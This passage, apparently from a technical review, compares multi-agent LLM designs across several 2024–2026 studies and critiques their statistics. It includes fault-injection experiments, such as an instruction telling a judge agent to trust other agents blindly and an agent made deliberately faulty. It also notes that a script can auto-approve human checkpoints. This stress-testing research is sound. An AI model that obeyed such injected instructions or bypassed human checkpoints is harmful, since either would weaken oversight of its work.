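These people have relevant experience, so their agreement is some evidence. But none of them gives a failure rate, with or without a checkpoint, and Asymbl and Empromptu.ai sell the kind of controlled system that their executives recommend. Nobody repeated the experiment, so their remarks aren't a replication of it. Sanyal describes a gated pipeline by the definition used here, which is the design that failed every time in the experiment. He and CIO distinguish it from "true" collaboration because the handoffs are fixed in advance and the agents don't negotiate. The pipelines reported to fail 100 percent of the time and the chains with checkpoints that experts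 recommend are therefore two versions of the same design.

McEntire's software, Pact, begins with an interview phase in which it raises ambiguities and can wait for a person to answer. Its documentation also includes a monitoring script that approves pending questions automatically so that the run can continue unattended, which means this checkpoint can easily become a formality. The documentation doesn't record whether anyone answered the questions in the contest benchmark. If someone did, their answers account for part of the perfect score.

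In the failed runs, the usefulness of a human checkpoint might have depended on where it was placed. A person waiting to approve the pipeline's finished plan would have had nothing to review, because the pipeline never finished one. A checkpoint triggered by time or spending, say after the first dollar, would have brought someone in while the agents were still comparing architectures, and that person could have picked one. The swarm needed help even earlier, before eight agents started writing code to interfaces that nobody had agreed on.

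## Controlled comparisons of designs on the same tasks

McEntire's experiment used one task, and its designs differed in several ways at once. Four larger experiments gave every design the same tasks and the same model, so differences in success came mostly from how the agents worked together. These experiments did not produce a single ranking of the designs. In the largest, a hierarchy raised average success from 35 to 63 percent on financial questions but cut it from 57 to 28 percent in a planning game.

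### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of these designs. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 260 combinations of a model, a design and a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring them). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their standard team had three working agents. In the independent design, the agents worked alone. In the decentralized design, they debated for three rounds, and in the centralized design, a coordinator directed them for up to five rounds.

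The table gives average success in percent across the models.

| Benchmark | Tasks per model | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for a junior analyst | 50 | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Workbench: office chores with 16 software tools | 100 | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: research across several websites | 100 | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
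| SWE-bench Verified: bugs in real software | 20 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line jobs | 20 | 34 | 35 | 32 | 28 |
| PlanCraft: crafting items in Minecraft | 100 | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

The percentages people usually quote from this study are changes relative to the single agent's success rate. On the financial questions, the centralized team's 80.8 percent gain was a rise of 28 percentage points, so it failed 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the single agent. On PlanCraft, every team did worse than the single agent, which failed 43 percent of the time. The hybrid, a coordinator whose workers can also message each other, had the smallest relative loss, 39 percent, and failed 65 percent of the time. The independent agents had the largest, 70 percent, and failed 83 percent of the time.

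Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the traces. A single agent working on a financial question searched one source at a time, starting with the news and then the company's official filings, and didn't cover enough of them. In the centralized team, one agent covered the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the company's operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. These parts hardly depend on each other, so the agents lost little when they summarised their results.

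In PlanCraft, crafting a Minecraft stone wall takes an agent three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks onto the crafting grid, and craft. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. A coordinator that gave the whole job to one worker might have lost much less performance. The result therefore shows the effect of splitting a job that should have stayed whole, and doesn't quite show that a hierarchy can't do the job.

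Results on the other four benchmarks are much closer, and most gaps are too small to support a ranking. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per model, so each model's score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Across all benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent.

Some of the paper's detailed figures are also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues report the hybrid's success on Workbench as about 62 percent in one place and 21 percent in another. They count eight models on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but their detailed results list nine, and the averages include all nine. Errors like these could easily account for a gap of two points, but not one of 28.

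### How equal the budgets were

The teams seem to have had more computation than the single agent, despite the rule that matched the maximum number of iterations. Kim and colleagues limited the single agent to ten iterations. Three decentralized agents could use 27 in total, with three rounds of three iterations per agent, and three centralized workers could use 45, with five such rounds.

The recorded runs show the same imbalance. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents 11.4, a decentralized team 26.1, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Kim and colleagues state that every design had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the single agent and the centralized team succeeded about equally often, and that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token. The centralized team must therefore have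 used about three times as many tokens.

The teams' extra turns make their losses on PlanCraft more striking, although each agent could take only three iterations at a time, which may have been too few for some items. The extra turns also make the gains on the financial questions less impressive, because a single agent with 27 turns could have read more filings. Nobody knows how much of the 28-point gap that would have closed.

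The same paper also compares team sizes, which McEntire's experiment did not. Kim and colleagues tried one, three, five, seven and nine agents with two Google models. Teams of the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved up to seven agents and then got worse. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralized team peaked at a smaller size, and the centralized team gained little beyond five agents. These results don't support McEntire's suggestion that failures simply increase with the number of agents. The number of turns does increase. Based on a curve fitted to the smaller teams, ten agents would need about 157 turns for a job that takes one agent seven.

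### What the 17.2 and the 4.4 measure

The study's best-known numbers are its "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a centralized team. These factors cannot be how many times as often each team failed as a single agent, because the single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, and even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high.

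The factors are instead values of the trace-level amplification mentioned earlier, which estimates extra work. Kim and colleagues base the estimate on token counts, with the single agent set at 1, but don't give a formula. They calculated one value per design and applied it to all six benchmarks, so the 17.2 for independent agents isn't evidence that they do especially badly on a particular kind of task.

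The ratio of failure rates is easy to work out from the average success rates in the paper.

| Design | Average failure rate | Ratio to the single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, then, three of the four team designs failed about as often as one agent, and the independent agents failed about a fifth more often. (The paper attributes these averages to all six benchmarks, but the single agent's figure matches the mean of only four, without SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.)

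It isn't clear what the 17.2 consists of. Independent agents never communicate, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them, yet this design has by far the highest estimate of work caused by coordination failures. They attribute this to individual agents' mistakes going straight into the final output unchecked. That is a reasonable explanation for why the design does badly, but the factor doesn't count wrong answers. In their statistical model, the factor on its own has no detectable effect on success once the other measures of coordination are included.

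A separate measure of factual errors is more believable. The designs in which agents check each other made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than the single agent on average, and the independent agents made 4.6 percent more. The independent agents also had lower success rates than both the centralized and the decentralized team on five of the six benchmarks. Comparing the agents' work seems to help, but by far less than the factor of four that people get when they divide 17.2 by 4.4.

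### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues also claim that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This makes sense because a team can improve only on tasks that a single agent fails, while coordination adds overhead to every task.

They derive the number from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. Let *P* be the single agent's success rate and *L* the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both rescaled to a common unit. The terms that involve team size are 0.040*L* − 0.236*PL*. More agents help as long as 0.040 is greater than 0.236*P*, which means *P* must be below 0.17. On the original scale, this threshold is a success rate of about 45 percent.

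The 0.040 estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or well below 45 percent.

Kim and colleagues appear to cite the wrong p-value when they call this threshold their study's most robust finding. They cite 0.004, from a test that allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. But in their tables that value belongs to the effect of *P* alone, which only means that teams also do well where a single agent does well. The threshold depends on the *PL* term, whose p-value in the same test is 0.105, which is weak evidence.

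Their other evidence comes from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, where the rule was right for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. In the individual scores, working in teams helped a model that did poorly alone and hurt one that did well. GPT-5-nano fixed one bug in 20 alone and seven in 20 as a centralized or decentralized team. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone and between six and 11 in teams.

But chance would produce some of this pattern. An agent that would solve 45 percent of such tasks in the long run could easily score 30 or 60 percent on a sample of 20. A team that is no better would probably beat an unlucky score of 30 percent and lose to a lucky 60. The count of 15 also seems to compare the single agent with the best of the four teams, which makes it easier for a team to win whenever the single agent scores low.

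Some of the averages are exceptions too. On Workbench, a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time, far above the threshold, but the decentralized team still did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded 34 percent of the time, below the threshold, but the centralized team did worse.

Tests on three newer models fit the general idea. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that the best team design raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 percent, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48. The two models that scored lower alone gained much more. The full formula had correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the combinations held back from the original data, but for all three newer models it predicted the hybrid when a centralized or decentralized team did best.

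The direction of the effect is probably right, but 45 percent shouldn't serve as a cut-off. If better models keep raising a single agent's success on a task, the case for using a team there weakens.

### Writing unit tests

Agha and Miqdad's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, compared how well a single agent, a sequence and a hierarchy wrote unit tests, which are short programs that check whether another program works. The tests were for solutions to 30 fairly complicated coding puzzles. Every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each design attempted every puzzle three times.

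In the sequence, a planner, a coder and a tester worked one after another and passed on structured documents. In the hierarchy, a supervisor split the task between an analyst and a writer, who reported back to it.

| Design | Successful runs, of 90 | Success | Mean cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73 | 81.1% | $0.083 | $0.10 |
| Sequence | 83 | 92.2% | $0.089 | $0.10 |
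| Hierarchy | 49 | 54.4% | $0.308 | $0.57 |

The hierarchy failed almost six times as often as the sequence and cost more than three times as much. It also did worse than the single agent, by a margin that is unlikely to be chance even if three attempts at a puzzle provide hardly more information than one. The sequence's lead over the single agent is less certain. The difference is ten runs out of 90, and a few puzzles that the single agent failed all three times could account for most of it.

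Agha and Miqdad blame the hierarchy's failures on a "supervisor information bottleneck", which they found in all of its failing tasks. Work and results had to pass through the supervisor, so the workers depended on what it passed on, as in the login job. The finding would be stronger if the bottleneck were absent from successful runs, but it might be a feature of the design that is present in every run.

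The problem may also be easy to fix. The description of a coding puzzle is short, so a supervisor could forward all of it to both workers. Agha and Miqdad did not tune the instructions for each design, and a hierarchy with better instructions might have come much closer to the single agent. They also warn that one model and one benchmark can't establish a general rule.

A more capable supervisor wouldn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues tested centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, mixing stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, a weaker coordinator with stronger workers did better than the reverse. The gaps were only two to five points on 100 questions, so this is weak evidence at best, but it fits the idea that what the workers get to see matters more than how capable the coordinator is.

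### Answering questions in five arrangements

In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to find the cheapest suitable model for each role in a team. As part of this work, they ran teams in which every agent used the same model, testing five arrangements on 1,585 questions each. Most of these questions call for a single answer rather than a long series of actions, so the experiment is much more informative about how agents combine opinions than about long jobs such as building software.

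Their "centralized" team also differs from the hierarchies above because no coordinator splits up the task. Three specialists answer the same question in parallel, and a fourth agent writes the final answer. In the sequential team, one agent answers, a second looks for mistakes, and another pair repeats the process.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

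| Benchmark (questions) | DeepSeek: single | DeepSeek: independent | DeepSeek: centralized | Qwen: independent | Qwen: centralized | Qwen: sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (256) | 74.6 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 81.6 |
| Graduate-level science (198) | 76.8 | 70.2 | 78.3 | 68.7 | 77.3 | 58.6 |
| Calling software functions (500) | 92.8 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 90.4 | 89.4 |
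| Competitive programming (131) | 36.6 | 40.5 | 32.8 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Questions needing several documents (500) | 52.6 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 57.0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 63.7 |

Of the two remaining arrangements, the decentralized team, whose members revise their answers after reading each other's, averaged 67.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The "dynamic" team, in which a selector decides after each step which role acts next, averaged 70.1 percent with the same model.

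The Qwen columns show how much the ranking can change when only the questions change. The sequence was the best of the three teams at mathematics, by about six points, and the worst at science, by ten. It was worst at science for all four models that allow a comparison of the three teams, from the smallest Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A second agent may find an error in a calculation more easily than one in a multiple-choice answer, where criticism might just as easily talk the next agent out of a correct choice. Cai and colleagues don't test this explanation.

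In the DeepSeek columns, the centralized team's advantage depended on a weak single-agent baseline. The team beat the single agent by nine points on the questions that need several documents, but when Cai and colleagues told the single agent to reason step by step, it reached 61.0 percent on those questions, level with the team. A single agent with automatically improved instructions averaged 68.2 percent over all five benchmarks, also level with the centralized team using its original instructions. Running the team cost about six times as much.

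Better instructions raised the centralized team's average to 69.8 percent, which made about as much difference as most changes of design. In any of these studies, an experimenter who writes better instructions for one design can easily mistake the improvement for an advantage of the design itself.

### Forecasting with the same information

A team often sees more information than a single agent because it runs more searches and reads more pages. If the team does better, the reason may be the extra information rather than the teamwork. Ao and colleagues, whose theorem on delegation came up earlier, argue that most published comparisons can't separate the two. For example, Kim and colleagues gave every design the same search tools for the financial questions, but a team that takes almost four times as many turns can gather far more material with them, so its gain could come from either.

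In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) ran five designs on the same 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All agents used Claude Opus 4.6 with web search turned off, and the events were resolved after the model's training data ended, so no design could look up or remember the answers.

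They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A forecast of 70 percent for an event that occurs scores 0.09, and lower is better. A standard formula splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here is a penalty for miscalibration, such as forecasting 90 percent for events that occur only 60 percent of the time. Resolution is the credit for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Two designs can have the same score for different reasons if, for example, one is overconfident and the other always forecasts close to 50 percent.

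Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance how each design would affect these parts, and three of their five predictions had the right direction. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The clearest hint of a difference was between a consensus-based design and the others.

100 questions are too few to detect a modest difference between the designs, so this result doesn't show that they are equally good. It's also unclear whether the designs used equal computing, because the paper's introduction says that each had the same token budget per question, while its abstract says that total computing varied by design and that only the length of each response had a fixed limit. The study doesn't yield a failure rate either, because a 70 percent forecast for something that doesn't happen isn't a failure in the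 way that a broken login page is.

### What changes the ranking

The best available explanation for the largest reversals is whether the task can be divided. Three agents can read about a company's news, filings and operations at the same time, but in the crafting game each step depends on the one before. The hierarchy also lost badly on unit tests for a single short program, which are hard to split because whoever writes them needs to know what the analysis found.

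Task difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and the financial questions (0.407), where teams did very well, scored almost the same as the crafting game (0.419), where teams did very badly. They also propose that teams stop helping above a score of about 0.40, but the largest gain in their study came on the financial questions, just above that threshold. The score isn't independent evidence either, because one of its three components is how much performance teams lost on the benchmark.

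The divisibility explanation has a similar but milder weakness, because it is easy to decide after seeing the results that the financial questions were divisible and the crafting game wasn't. A better test would take one task and vary only how much its parts depend on each other. For example, several teams could build the login service, some with an agreed list of field names and some without. The list would make the database, server and page nearly separate jobs, so each agent would need to know much less about what the others are doing. If the explanation is right, the list should help the teams much more than it helps a single agent.

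On this view, how well a job divides depends partly on how people define its parts. A job that looks like a single piece may split cleanly once someone specifies what each part must accept and return.

Some differences recur across the studies. Teams cost more than a single agent in every study that reports both, though the extra cost ranged from 7 percent for the sequence that wrote unit tests to about six times for the centralized question-answering team. Agents that never compare their work usually do worse than agents that do, with exceptions on Terminal-Bench, in competitive programming and in function calling. Teams have greatly outperformed a single agent mainly where the single agent did poorly.

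By contrast, neither the hierarchy nor the decentralized team consistently beats the other. The decentralized team did better on four of the six benchmarks in the table, and the hierarchy did better on two. McEntire's results were very different, with the swarm missing almost twice as many points as the hierarchy. However, his swarm coordinated only through shared files, while the decentralized agents here talk to each other.

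### The missing test of gates

These experiments provide little evidence about gated pipelines. Kim and colleagues didn't include a pipeline. In Cai and colleagues' sequential team, the second agent can criticise an answer but can't stop the work from moving on. The sequence that Agha and Miqdad studied for writing unit tests comes closer to a gate because it ends with a tester. But they compared it with designs that lacked both the tester and the planner, so its 92 percent success rate can't be credited to the checking.

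To measure what a gate does, an experimenter would have to run two versions of the same sequence, one in which a rejection stops the work and one in which it doesn't. They would also have to record *d*, the share of bad work that the gate rejects, and *f*, the share of good work that it rejects. Without such a comparison, even if the 100 percent for McEntire's pipeline and the 92 percent for this sequence are both accurate, we couldn't tell from them whether a new pipeline should have gates.

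## Experiments that inject faults

Experimenters can test what a check does through fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting an agent or a message and seeing whether the system still gets the job right. In the login job, they could delete the lockout rule from the specification and see whether any agent restores it.

Fault injection measures how far an error spreads, but not how often errors arise. None of the experiments below measures *q*, the share of runs in which a fault strikes. If a design fails at a rate *F* with the fault and *C* without it, its overall failure rate is *qF* + (1 − *q*)*C*. Suppose two designs have the same *C* but fail 97 and 47 percent of the time once a fault strikes. Their overall failure rates differ by half a percentage point if faults strike one run in 100, and by 25 points if they strike half of all runs.

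### Lost and damaged messages

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a study of more than 29,000 runs in which they interfered with the messages between agents. The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, bugs in real software and office work. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and the researchers ran most conditions three times.

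The three designs sent messages along these routes, where X marks the handoff of the worker's evidence:

```
Sequential     Planner --> Worker --X--> Verifier --> Decision

Flat           Planner --> Worker --X--> Verifier --> Decision
                              |                          ^
                              +--------------------------+

Hierarchical   Supervisor --> Worker --X--> Supervisor
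```

In some runs, the message never arrived or missed its deadline. In others, an old message replaced the current one, or the message was readable but lacked required parts or had an altered meaning.

When a fault was injected, the flat design completed 53.0 percent of its runs, compared with 3.3 percent for the sequential design and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical one. These rates include tasks that a team would have failed without the fault. Clean-conditional loss, which leaves those tasks out, was 96.5 to 97.2 percent for the sequential and hierarchical designs, whichever model they used, and 36.8 to 61.6 percent for the flat design.

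### The second route

The flat design did better because it sends a second copy of the evidence along the extra arrow in the diagram, and that copy leaves before the experimenters tamper with the message. When the evidence failed to arrive by the main route, the flat design succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two. When the fault was introduced earlier, in the request to the worker or in a tool's reply, the designs' success rates differed by less than one percentage point because both copies then carried the same fault.

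The headline figures therefore depend heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six fault conditions behind the 53.0 percent affected the handoff, where the second route helps. If half the faults had occurred earlier, the gap would have been roughly 30 points rather than 50. The scoring also widens the gap, because on tasks that require the expected evidence, a chain that loses its only copy of that evidence fails regardless of its answer.

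Being able to fetch lost information again can protect a run, as a second route does. In the website administration tasks, the worker called its tools repeatedly, so it often received more replies after one was lost. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs with a lost reply, using DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical designs. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. Both designs also failed every time the evidence was lost at the handoff, after which there were no more tool calls.

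The sequential and hierarchical designs also had no ordinary retry mechanism. In a separate study of 1,098 runs, resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised the success rate under those faults from 0 to 100 percent. The flat design would probably lose much of its lead if the sequential design could resend lost messages.

Resending doesn't repair a damaged message, because the second copy has the same damage. When messages had missing parts, a check that detected them and fetched fresh evidence raised the success rate from 55.6 to 100 percent. But the check works only while some source is intact. When Zhou and colleagues damaged every route, neither the sequential nor the flat design succeeded in any of 18 runs, with or without protection.

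Changing the model helped much less than changing the routes. Across a mixed set of faults, switching models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat design rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent.

### How many failures were silent

Zhou and colleagues had complete records for 8,335 failures. Of these, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. A missing message usually causes visible trouble, and none of the failures from lost or late evidence were silent. When a readable message arrived with parts missing, 76.2 percent of failures were silent, compared with 26.3 percent when the message's meaning had changed.

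The second route hardly changed how often silent failures occurred, but it prevented other failures, so silent ones made up a much larger share of the remaining failures.

| Design | Runs that failed | Runs that failed silently | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 94.6% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| Hierarchical | 94.7% | 17.1% (worked out from the share) | 18.1% |
| Flat | 32.1% | 16.6% | 51.6% |

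(The table covers only matched runs with complete records, which is why the flat design fails less often here than in the headline figures.)

Silent failures occur in about one faulted run out of six in all three designs, so the last column does not show that the flat design hides more errors. The designs differ in the share of failures that come with a warning. A person who checks only the runs that stop or report an error would find about four in five failures in the sequential design, but only half in the flat design.

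Some of these silent failures still gave the right answer. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. An auditor would also count it as a failure, but a customer who only wanted the answer might not.

The most harmful kind of damage depends on the task. With the flat design, missing parts caused every bug-fixing run to fail, while changed meaning caused only 3.1 percent to fail. In the shopping tasks, changed meaning was more harmful, causing 99.6 percent of runs to fail, compared with 53.0 percent for missing parts.

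*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies "gray failures", in which an agent keeps replying in the correct format while the quality of its work stays low. In its peer network, neighbouring agents score every contribution, and an agent whose scores remain poor stops receiving work until it recovers. With some agents degraded, the network answered 83.9 percent of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 80.7 percent for the best rival system, and used less than half as many tokens. The gain in accuracy is small, but the experiment shows that a swarm can have gates without a coordinator.

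### Loops that send work back

A second route preserves correct information, but if an agent makes a mistake, every copy contains it and somebody has to send the work back. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three existing systems, using GPT-5 and the older DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT is a one-way pipeline that writes code. In Table-Critic, a judge examines answers to questions about tables and returns faulty ones for correction. In Camel, one agent instructs another, and in this study the pair shopped on a simulated website.

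Their robustness score is the share of originally successful tasks that still succeed after the fault, so it is the reverse of clean-conditional loss.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT, one-way | Table-Critic, with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't work | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for an agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
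| A contradictory or vague request | at most 14% | 17–41% |

According to the abstract, designs with loops neutralise "over 40%" of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. The closest figure in the results is the 45-point gap in success rates on faulty plans with DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-5, the gap on the same fault is about 33 points. The "over 40%" is therefore a difference between two success rates for one type of fault, not the share of faults that loops repaired.

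The loop may not explain the whole gap either, because each system worked on its own benchmark. A wrong answer to a question about a table may be easier to correct than a program built from a bad plan. Each condition also ran only once. Camel completed only 33 to 38 percent of its tasks with no fault injected, so it would probably have failed some of the tasks it solved on a second attempt under the same conditions. The robustness score counts such failures as effects of the fault.

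The blind-trust fault is more informative about the loop, because it disabled the check inside the same system. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept everything and then planted errors in the answers. With GPT-5, only 6 percent of the tasks survived, because the judge followed the instruction. DeepSeek-V3 often criticised the answers despite the instruction, which saved 71 percent. This experiment comes close to the missing test of gates, which would compare the same sequence with and without a working check. It falls short because Jia and colleagues did not plant the same errors while the judge was free to reject them.

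*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tests its designs on the same questions, which require facts from several documents, so differences between benchmarks don't affect the comparison. With one of its three models, a mesh of connected agents answered 38 percent correctly, and a workflow with feedback answered 34 percent. After the experimenters put factual errors into the input that all the agents shared, the mesh fell to 8 percent and the feedback workflow only to 28. The extra agents in the mesh had all read the same errors, so their answers weren't independent. It is less clear why the feedback helped, but a second look may make an agent more likely to notice a claim that conflicts with what it already knows.

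When an agent lost important information, MetaGPT still completed over 90 percent of its tasks, compared with about 67 percent for Camel. MetaGPT did well because its agents post messages to a shared pool, where a later agent can look up what an earlier one left out. Zhou's flat design did well for the same reason.

Neither system in the table coped well with contradictory or vague requests. Some agents noticed the problem but had no way to ask the user, so they guessed. A checkpoint where the agent stops and asks would address this fault, though Jia and colleagues didn't test one.

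### An older result in favour of hierarchies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that a hierarchy does no better than a chain. The researchers made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were short programs, trick arithmetic, translation and judging which of two texts is better. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the effect sizes are out of date.

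On a scale from 0 to 100, hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points on average, flat ones 10.5 and linear ones 23.7. These averages match the detailed scores, but the paper's conclusion gives 12.1 and 9.2 percent for hierarchical systems, which are their relative losses with GPT-3.5 alone. None of these numbers is a failure rate, because the scale combines success rates with a score for translation quality.

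The hierarchies in this study were unusual. In one, two agents debate the same question and a judge decides. Huang and colleagues credit the low losses to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question, so a good answer can replace a bad one. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor has only one worker and sees only one answer. In the hierarchy for the login job, each worker builds a different part, so the coordinator has no second version of the server code to compare with the first. The 5.5-point figure is evidence for duplicating work under a judge, and it doesn't apply to a hierarchy that only divides the work.

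| Study | Most resilient design | What allowed it to recover | Least resilient design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Chain with a bypass ("flat") | A second copy of the evidence | Single route with no retry ("sequential" and "hierarchical") |
| Jia and colleagues, faulty plans | Critique loop | A judge that sends work back | One-way pipeline |
| Huang and colleagues | Debate or criticism under a higher-level agent ("hierarchical") | Several answers to one question | One-way pipelines ("linear") |

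The studies seem to conflict mostly because they name designs differently. In each study, the design that did best had either another source for the damaged information or an agent that could reject it, and the worst had little of either. Huang and colleagues also compared a leader and three workers with a group of peers that all exchange answers. On arithmetic, the peers lost 8 and 12 points under the two kinds of fault, and the led group lost 6 and 8. The test had 50 questions, so the groups differed by only one or two questions.

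The main comparison also never made the judge faulty. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested errors in different positions in a system with a central supervisor. An error planted in the supervisor caused system-wide failure 100 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 percent for an error planted in a worker. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the coordinator can correct the workers' errors but no one can correct its own.

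Huang and colleagues also repaired a linear system without changing its basic order. On coding tasks with GPT-3.5, one faulty agent cut the success rate of a three-agent pipeline from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. They then told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that could rewrite messages. The success rate rose to 75.0 percent, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss. With no faults, the rate was 76.8 percent with these additions, almost the same as without them, so the added checks can't have done much harm by rejecting good work. However, the instructions warned the agents that a "vicious" colleague might be present. A reviewer in ordinary use gets no such warning and may be less suspicious.

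The same pipeline runs its code through an outside program that reports errors, and inserted syntax mistakes lowered its success rate only from 76.2 to 75.6 percent. Silent mistakes, which left the code runnable but wrong, lowered it to 40.9 percent.

### What planted faults leave out

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Robustness scores and clean-conditional loss both use tasks that the team can solve, so the other agents often know enough to notice the mistake. Natural errors are more common on hard tasks, where the checker may miss the same things as the worker. In addition, a different model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the more subtle errors in Jia and colleagues' experiments. A gate that catches 80 percent of planted errors could easily catch a smaller share of the errors the system makes on its own.

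The size of a planted fault is also hard to control. When Huang and colleagues instructed a GPT-3.5 agent to put syntax errors in 20 percent of its lines, it did so in 1.6 percent on average. Chen and colleagues found that agents built on newer models could often use an ability they had been told they lacked, which can hide the harm done by sending work to the wrong agent. The team therefore simulated a degraded agent by giving it a weaker model.

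A planted error can even improve the result. In one of Huang and colleagues' coding runs, an inserted bug led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent also fixed an older bug nearby. Without the inserted bug, the agents might not have looked at that code.

Some faults are difficult to inject. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls, but doesn't yet cover faults in memory or coordination. For example, two peers might both write the password check even though every message is intact and every agent does good work. Inserting one faulty message can't reproduce this, so fault-injection experiments may underestimate how much trouble swarms have dividing a job.

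Failures that occurred without injection provide a partial check on these experiments. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found a strong association between a system's design and the types of failure in its recorded runs. Withheld and ignored information stood out in one-way pipelines, which is consistent with the experiments on lost messages. But these results give each type's share of failures, so we can't use them to find the missing *q*.

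## Failures annotated in recorded runs

To learn how systems fail without planted faults, researchers record ordinary runs and label the failures they find in the traces. The best-known work of this kind is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint published in March and revised up to October of that year. It reports both each system's failure rate and the share of failures by type, two sets of percentages that readers often confuse.

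### How people and a model labelled the traces

Six annotators studied about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They began without a list of failure types. They noted each problem they saw, compared it with earlier notes, and continued until they stopped finding new kinds of problems.

Three of the annotators then tested whether they understood the list in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

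κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the first five traces they reached only 0.24. They rewrote, merged and split the definitions and tried again on five new traces, reaching 0.92, and then on another five, reaching 0.84. The published kappa of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds, so it rests on ten traces. The three had also worked out the definitions together, and a newcomer with only the written list would probably agree with them less often.

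To label more traces, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model definitions of the failure types and some worked examples. This LLM judge matched the human labels 94 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Chance agreement is high (about 74 percent, as implied by those two figures) because most failure types are absent from most traces. The judge found 77 percent of the failures that people had marked, and about one in six of the failures it marked had no matching human label. The preprint is inconsistent about whether this check used five or ten traces.

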